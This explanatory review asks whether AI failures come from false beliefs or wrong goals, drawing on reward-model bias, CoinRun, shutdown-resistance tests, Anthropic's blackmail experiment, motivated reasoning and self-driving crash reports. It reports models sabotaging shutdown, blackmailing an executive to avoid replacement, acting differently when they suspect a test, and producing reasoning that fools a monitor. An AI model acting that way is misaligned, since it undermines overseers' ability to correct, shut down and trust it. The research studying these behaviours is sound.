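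People's own beliefs can enter the reward in a similar way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people often favour something because they expect it to lead to what they really want. A reward model may treat this means as an end. In the paper's example, confusing the two even slightly causes severe misalignment, and this can happen when people's beliefs about the means are true.

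For chatbots, two well-known correlates of a good answer are length and agreement with the user. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, and reports much less sensitivity to both correlates. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists the bias toward agreement as still unsolved in other reward models. It tests for this bias using only questions that a reward model answers correctly when the user makes no suggestion. If the model then prefers a wrong answer that the user has suggested, the cause can't be an inability to identify the right one.

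Removing one correlate may also shift the reward model towards another. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) made reward models indifferent to length, but they became more sensitive to whether an answer stayed on topic, which is closer to what people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that optimization pressure moves to the remaining biases, and cites evidence that a policy trained to exploit either length or agreement also exploits the other more. It adds that longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more useful information. A reward model that ignored length completely could therefore also misjudge answers.

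### When a system's own actions become false evidence

A system can also create a misleading correlate by acting. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how this happens with *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a series and include today's language models. Suppose one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

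When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random, as it should, since the expert opened each box half the time. But it then treats its choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which reveal nothing about what was already true. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

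P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken that action. It is good evidence when the expert acts and worthless when the model does.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. After the model's first pull, its estimate of the chance that it has found the best arm should be:

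| Result of the first pull | If the model counts its choice as evidence | If it treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

The chance was 20% before the pull, so the deluded model becomes more confident even when it loses. Choosing an arm multiplies its odds relative to any other arm by 6, and a loss divides them by only 3, so every losing pull doubles the odds. In one simulated run, the model pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. Two of the three runs shown for this method settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with interventions came to favour the best one.

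The fault is in the model's beliefs, though its behaviour could look like a preference for the bad arm. If we told it which arm was best, its own choices would no longer count as evidence, and the two formulas would lead to the same behaviour. For the same reason, delusions do little harm when the model's observations already reveal the hidden facts.

Chatbots are at risk because their own earlier sentences look like the rest of the text they are given. In an imagined conversation in the paper, a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The user corrects it twice, and each time it returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. Developers can prevent such errors by letting the model act during training and having an expert who knows the hidden facts show what it should have done. No number of recordings is enough on its own, because if the model picks a different action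 from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case with different hidden facts.

### The coin at the end of the level

Some agents keep going to the place where they found rewards in training, and it is hard to tell whether they are mistaken or have the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test, and the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may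 only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. On this reading, the agent wants to reach the right-hand end. But it may instead want the reward and wrongly believe the reward is at the end, which would make it like the misinformed robot. Both explanations fit all its behavior in training and in the test.

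Accurate information about the reward would help tell them apart, as it did with the two robots at the bridge. But the CoinRun agent can't receive such information because it sees only the screen and doesn't learn during the test.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can observe the rewards it has received so far. In training, it accompanied a partner that always knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected one penalty after another. This suggests that following the partner had become its goal. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had little reason to learn that penalties can mean the partner is wrong, and it may have been unable to use that information.

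The CoinRun agent's internal workings provide better evidence. The agent has a *critic*, which predicts future reward, and an *actor*, which chooses moves and is trained using the critic's predictions. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The agent therefore had a false belief about reward, at least in the sense that it stored a wrong prediction.

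When the researchers made the end wall permeable, however, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic predicted the most reward. An agent seeking reward at that spot would have stopped, so the agent was not following the critic's prediction. Correcting that prediction would not redirect the actor without more training. The result doesn't prove that the agent wanted to go right, because it may only have had a habit of doing so.

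Shah, Varma and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it performs some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. A competent agent with a false belief about reward could also meet this definition, so the name "goal misgeneralization" doesn't settle whether the error is in the agent's goal or in its beliefs.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Training on such levels could correct a false belief or change a wrong goal, so the fix is the same on either reading. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that doesn't require developers to know in advance which levels separate the intended goal from its correlate. But they must be able to train on those levels once they are found, and the reward there must be correct.

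The diagnosis matters more for a system that can take instructions, because a sentence might correct a false belief, though it doesn't always. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown numbers that it had to ask the user for. The instructions told it to give the answer once it knew every value, but when asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

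Writers on AI risk disagree about how much such cases prove. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the coin agent to illustrate how a system can acquire misaligned goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls studies of this kind the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the known cases are too mild to support fears of catastrophe and that many involve very simple systems. One of its examples, from Langosco and colleagues' paper, is an agent that was rewarded for opening chests and learned to hoard the keys. It argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. This is a fair point about extrapolating from small agents, but a model's ability to explain a mistake doesn't establish that it would avoid making it.

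Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of more recent systems and rated goal misgeneralization only "weakly plausible", because the evidence was sparse or came from narrow experiments. They stress that the low rating reflects the limits of the tests and is not evidence of safety. Neither critique depends on the possibility that the agents were merely mistaken, which further weakens the case for goal misgeneralization because an agent that runs past a coin may not have a misaligned goal.

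### What robustness requires

An agent that relies on a correlate can do well only while the correlation lasts. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, formalize this as a theorem. They consider an agent that makes one decision to maximize a known utility, and ask how well it does under *local interventions*, which change a variable in its environment in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. Examples include fixing a brake light to "off" or moving every object in an image to the left. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

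Suppose that, after every such change and every random mixture of them, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible. Then, for almost all decision problems of this kind, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. The reconstructed model is exact if δ = 0, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an agent with an accurate enough causal model can work out a good decision after any of these changes.

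Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Knowing which symptoms accompanied which diseases on the old ward isn't enough.

The theorem also explains why more recordings may not fix causal confusion. A large enough dataset shows how often two variables occur together, but in general it can't show which causes the other. An agent that copes with every change must have got that information from interventions or from assumptions built into its design.

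The result assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which few real systems come close to doing. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment on the way to the outcome, which rules out driving and CoinRun. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and Richens and colleagues later proved the related theorem about recovering transition probabilities from an agent that pursues many goals.

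Even if the theorem does extend, it doesn't show which of the two readings of the coin agent is correct. It implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly after some change, but an agent with a good causal model can also do badly. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end would run past the coin even with a perfect causal model of CoinRun.

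## Controlled experiments: changing what a language model believes

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can be given facts in plain words. But a sentence meant to change its beliefs can have other effects, because the model may also interpret it as an order, the opening of a story or a sign that someone is testing it.

### Ways to supply a belief

The simplest way to change what a model believes is to edit its prompt, for example by adding that an email account is real. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set in training), so any lasting goals should stay the same too. But the model may only act as if the statement is true, without believing it.

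Researchers can instead plant evidence in the emails or files that the model reads and let it draw its own conclusion, without changing its weights or instructions. But the model may distrust the evidence or infer something the researchers didn't intend.

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model further on thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and scripts that treat the fact as true. Researchers can then use the same prompt to test the model with and without the belief, but the training changes the weights and may alter the model's goals as well as its beliefs. The documents don't have to be convincing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a Llama model rated many of them as highly likely to be machine-written and still updated its beliefs when trained on them.

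Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make models believe a fact given in a prompt as deeply as one learned in training. They trained models on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked field of the prompt. Then they put a new false fact in the field. They counted a model as believing the new fact if it acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In another test, a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong. The original model held on to the fact in fewer than 1% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%.

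The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact, the original model scored 0.53 on this count, compared with 0.01 after a true one. The trained model scored 0.01 after both. This method is closer to reading the robot's stored probability than relying on the model's statements about itself, though it detects only whether the model marks the fact as false.

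The side effects can be large. On average, the original model gave invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", a 1% chance of being real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34%. The combined method did less damage, at 12%. All the models did about equally well on three standard tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the side effects.

A prompt can also change a model's belief when researchers only want it to lie. To test lie detectors, researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation, then prompt it to say the opposite in another. Smith and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini. They used the *system prompt*, a developer's standing instructions to the model, to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong evidence or prompts designed to break its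 rules. If Gemini had merely been following instructions, "Pretend you are Qwen" should have worked equally well, but it didn't. By contrast, when a prompt cast Gemini as a character such as a secret service agent, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement in the Qwen prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, so a detector that labelled its answer a lie would be wrong. They suggest that plausibility explains why this prompt differed from the role-play prompts, since Gemini rated it as far more likely to occur in real use. It would therefore help to check how plausible a model finds a prompt before using it to change a belief.

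### Why models resisted shutdown

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports an experiment by Palisade Research in which each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer it was running on would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 and two other OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

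Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. Others pointed out that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Schlatter and colleagues therefore told the models to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Resistance fell, but codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the conflict in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also from July 2025. They built a similar environment and used a stricter measure. A run of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down, so looking at a file first counted as a failure.

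| Instructions and setting | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Same priority, and shutdown means being wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance mention, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

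The last two rows are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted being wiped, and finishing its maths problems shouldn't have made it more willing to shut down. However, Schlatter and colleagues found that every model they tested resisted more when warned that it would "never run again", though they thought the models probably recognized the warning as fiction.

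Some of Gemini's failures were plain belief errors. It sometimes did nothing after the notice because it thought that was how to comply, so the clearer instructions also included a direction to carry on. It also often wondered whether the notice was part of the puzzle, and did so in 89% of the failures that occurred despite an advance warning. If the puzzle had been to get around the shutdown, sabotage would have been the right answer.

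It is less clear whether the statement of priorities corrected a belief or outweighed a goal. If Gemini wanted to do whatever its user most wanted, and wrongly thought that this was to finish the maths, the new instruction would have worked like accurate information about the bridge. If Gemini instead wanted to finish its tasks and also gave some weight to orders, a stronger order would have worked like a higher penalty for falling, leaving the original goal in place. Both accounts predict every row of the table.

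A reader of the Google DeepMind post made roughly the second argument. The reader argued that the models did reason that shutdown would obstruct their goal, as theorists had long predicted, but gave explicit instructions more weight. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a capable system might find. One of the researchers replied that the results need no more general explanation than a model following instructions and seeing that shutdown would stop it from completing this particular task.

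The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models avoided shutdown, so Codex-mini's 47% under explicit instructions doesn't necessarily count against the ambiguity account. A reader of Palisade's report rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that gave the model points for finishing the task unless a shutdown notice came, and after that only for shutting down. Codex-mini then avoided shutdown once in 100 runs, and o3 and o4-mini never did. The reader had adjusted the wording using two of these models, so these rates may be somewhat too low.

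This reader suggested that the scoring rule worked because the models had trained on automatically graded problems and still acted as if a hidden grader were watching. Another reader pointed out that the models might believe there is a grader, or they might know there isn't one and try to satisfy it anyway. The first would be a belief error and the second a value error. Showing the models convincing evidence that nobody was grading the run could help separate the two, but neither group tried that.

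Resistance was also limited to certain models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Blackmail, and what the model said about the test

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic misalignment*, a study of more serious misconduct. In the experiment, a model managed the email of a fictional company. It read in the inbox that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers had removed gentler options, for example by making other managers unreachable. Most of the 16 models they tested sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

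The study varied both the model's goal and the evidence in the emails. In one condition, the system prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the emails described a replacement with opposite priorities. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described a replacement with exactly the same priorities as the model.

| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had opposite goals | Blackmail when the replacement had the same goals |
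|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost stopped blackmailing, as one would expect of an agent that cares about its goal and learns that the goal is safe. But the second condition both changed the evidence and removed the assigned goal, so we can't tell from the table which change mattered. The models also didn't always accept the evidence, and in some runs they objected that the claim about the new system's priorities "cannot be verified". When the emails said that the model would not be replaced and there was no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

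Anthropic then told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. Across 500 runs, the model said the situation was real in 21.4%, said it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and took no position in the rest. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was an evaluation.

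We can't conclude from these 500 runs that believing the situation to be real causes blackmail, because nobody controlled what the model believed. All the runs had the same prompt, and they differed only because a language model picks its words partly at random. A run that began by dwelling on the ethics of the situation might have become both more suspicious and more restrained. A run that was already heading towards blackmail might have called the situation real because threats make sense only if there is someone to threaten. In either case, what the model said about the situation would accompany the behaviour without causing it. Anthropic also cautions that such statements may not reflect what the model believed.

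Adding the notice was itself an intervention, and it seems to have had a large effect. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on the goals. With it, the overall rate can't have been above 30%, even if every run that took no position ended in blackmail. But the notice made the model consider a question it might otherwise have ignored, without giving it a belief in either direction.

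Sutradhar and Roger came closer to the missing experiment. They ran a version of the blackmail scenario on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that they had trained to accept supplied facts. They told it that the email account was a live corporate one and that the time notices came from an ordinary scheduler:

| Where the statement appeared | Blackmail in 120 runs |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 |
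| In the marked field for facts | 8 |
| In the system prompt | 13 |
| In the user's message | 20 |

The statement had no clear effect. This doesn't refute the explanation suggested by Opus 4's runs, because there was little suspicion to remove. Before receiving the statement, the Qwen model had said it was in a test in only 5 of 120 runs. Sutradhar and Roger also don't claim that the model believed the statement.

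Changing the goal had a clearer effect. The model blackmailed in 23 of 60 runs when the system prompt told it to pursue practical results over ethical concerns, compared with 11 of 60 without a goal. When the same goal was given as a fact about the assistant in the marked field, the model blackmailed in 14 runs. Three other goals, including one about careful AI development, did not raise the rate.

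The same experiment shows that a method for changing a model's beliefs can itself greatly change the model's behaviour. Before any training, the Qwen model blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs. After training meant only to make it accept facts, and before the researchers supplied any, it blackmailed in 33 of 240, a drop of almost three quarters. A researcher who compared the original model with a trained one that had received a reassuring fact could easily have attributed this drop to the fact.

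Newer models behave much better in the original scenario. *From 8B to frontier* reports that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in every condition tested, while DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94%. Researchers have since turned to other kinds of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) stress that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead. In one of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with its users' work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. They call such a small comparison weak evidence, but it shows no sign of the large gap seen in Opus 4.

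### When training bends the reasoning

All these interventions assume that a model takes in a fact and then decides what to do. Training can also produce *motivated reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence to favour a conclusion that lets it continue what it is already doing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) described this in models trained to please users, using an idea from the psychology of human self-justification.

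Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, ran experiments in five settings. In each, they used reinforcement learning to give a small Llama model a tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, choosing safe options over risky ones, or preferring a reward now to a larger one later. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but apart from a penalty for bad formatting, only the answer affected the reward. They then gave the model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to apply them.

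As training went on, the models followed the principles less and argued more often that they were following them. One justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so help combat racism. Another, whose principles favoured long-term benefit, took the immediate reward and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". A model trained to choose safe options argued that principles favouring risk supported its choices, and a model trained to choose risky options reinterpreted cautious principles in the same way.

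This is the reverse of the misinformed robot's case. Training made a choice attractive, and the model produced beliefs to support it. A belief intervention on such a model could easily mislead an investigator. If told that the user will certainly need the item in a year, the model might accept this and produce another reason to take the reward now. Correcting one stated belief after another would not fix the fault, which is in what the training rewarded.

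The reasoning also misled other models. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of the same Llama model as a monitor to check answers against the principles. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly flagged an answer when it saw the answer alone, but approved it after reading the reasoning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Gemini also scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within one point of Gemini's.

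Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, where the written text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could accurately report thinking that was itself biased. It could also have chosen its answer first and written the justification afterward, in which case its beliefs may never have changed. The text alone can't show which of these happened, which is one reason to examine the model's internal activity. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tries to detect motivated reasoning from that activity, both before and after the model writes out its reasoning.

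Howe and Carroll trained only one small model and ran each experiment once. In the main version, they asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which invites rationalization. When they only told it to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. Developers are unlikely to train a model entirely on data that contradicts its later instructions, and nobody knows what effect smaller conflicts would have. Investigators had to consider the possibility of motivated reasoning in 2026, after models attacked real computer systems that the models had described as simulated.

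### Failures without a stable cause

The model may have no stable belief or goal behind its behaviour, although every explanation so far has assumed one. Claude Opus 4 received the same notice 500 times and gave different answers about whether its situation was real, so it is hard to say that it believed either answer before it started writing.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

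error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes nearly cancel out.

Coding tasks show how this works. Score a program 1 if it passes a software test and 0 if it fails, and suppose that the model's programs pass with probability p. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

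p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

Over many tests, the score depends on how the failures are spread. An agent that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, while one that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, although both fail equally often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Their main finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but this explains only part of the pattern. When the researchers divided the answers to each science question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were about as accurate but less consistent. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

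Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that badly specified training objectives could still make bias the larger problem, and that their tasks didn't test this.

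*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* strongly criticizes the conclusion, arguing that the share of a model's error that is random is a poor measure of danger. By that measure, a superhuman system whose few mistakes were random would count as highly incoherent, while a broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. For example, the coding formula gives an incoherence score of 0.9 to a model that passes a test nine times in ten and 0 to a model that never passes. The essay also points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions.

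A reply from the paper's side acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing, especially in the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, overstated what the results meant for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results could also be explained by something unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but proposes dividing incoherence into kinds with different causes and remedies.

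The finding about length survives most of these objections, but it doesn't help to separate beliefs from values. The misinformed robot and the reckless robot both cross the bridge every time, so all of their error is bias. The measure can identify failures caused by variance, which can be fixed without changing a model's beliefs or goals. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Engineers can average answers to exam questions, but they can't do the same for an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

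Variance also makes belief interventions harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in one run in ten, a single replay with one fact changed will probably show no misbehavior, whether or not the fact mattered. An investigator first has to repeat the unchanged episode many times to learn how often the model misbehaves. Even then, the result may be unclear. With 120 runs in each condition, Sutradhar and Roger couldn't tell whether a rise from 13 cases of blackmail to 20 was more than chance.

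## Accident reports: two self-driving car crashes

A self-driving car is in one way easier to examine than a language model, because its designers build separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and choose a manoeuvre, and the car records their outputs. After a crash, investigators can often see how the car classified the objects on the road and what manoeuvre it planned.

### Tempe, March 2018

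On the night of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system registered. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

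The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its category. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's category changed, the system ignored its previous positions. That left a single position, which doesn't show whether something is moving, so the system repeatedly treated the woman as stationary.

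| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
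| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Remembering her positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her category had lasted long enough for the system to use her earlier positions, and it still predicted that she would move along the left lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned that goal only near marked crossings. Elsewhere, it had to predict a crossing from the pedestrian's tracked movement, which required her category to stay the same.

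Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for this. The company trained the operators who sat in its test cars to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with newer software. This version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking with more than 4 seconds left, and the simulated car didn't hit her.

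Uber had changed several parts of the software, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of changing the system's beliefs. But a rough calculation suggests that an accurate prediction would have been enough to prevent the crash. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 80 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Stopping in that distance required braking at 20²/(2 × 80) = 2.5 metres per second squared. The old system allowed braking at up to 7 metres per second squared, so the car could have stopped without any change to its emergency rules.

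### A second without braking

The system had correctly predicted a collision by 1.2 seconds before impact, yet it did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

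Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a judgement about how to weigh two kinds of harm. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, H the harm that immediate braking would prevent if it is, and C the harm that needless braking would cause if it isn't. Braking at once is better when

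pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H)

If H is 99 times as large as C, the car should brake whenever the hazard has more than a 1% chance of being real. A designer who makes the car wait must think that most alarms are false, that needless braking is very harmful, or that waiting does little damage.

False alarms can be dangerous. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a safety recall notice, covers 1,194 driving systems made by the robotaxi company Cruise. The systems could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, increasing the risk of a crash. According to Smart Cities Dive, the regulator's investigation included data on 7,632 hard-braking events.

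Uber's delay also relied on the operator braking in time, which would make H small. In Tempe, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Managers rarely checked the video from the camera that faced her. The system gave her no warning when the one-second delay began and sounded its alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact. The designers' value choice depended on their false belief that someone would be watching the road.

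The rule against braking just to soften a collision is harder to defend, because by then the system had spent a second checking the hazard. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, reaching its permitted maximum as quickly as Uber later allowed, it would have hit the woman at roughly 23 mph instead of 39, ignoring any lag in the brakes. This would have required changing only how the system responded, not its world model at that moment.

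The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

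Uber repaired both kinds of fault. It changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when the category changed, and to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, kept Volvo's system on and put a second person in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

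### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) released an engineering review of the crash that it had commissioned from the consulting firm Exponent. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the car's software estimated which side had been hit and how severe the collision was, and then chose a response. It located the impact using its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. But the pedestrian was low on the ground, and the car's body hid all of her except a raised leg from the laser sensors the software relied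 on. The leg stuck out towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The software therefore recorded a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision of this kind, but its response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software determined that the car still had to move.

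Unlike in Tempe, the failure to keep recognizing a pedestrian did not affect the choice to pull over, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. It was wrong about where she was and where the edge of the lane was. If it had located her correctly, it would have made an emergency stop, according to Exponent. If it had located the lane edge correctly, it would probably have kept the car still too, since the car was already in an acceptable place to stop. Like the misinformed robot at the bridge, the robotaxi would have made a better choice under its existing rules if its beliefs had been accurate.

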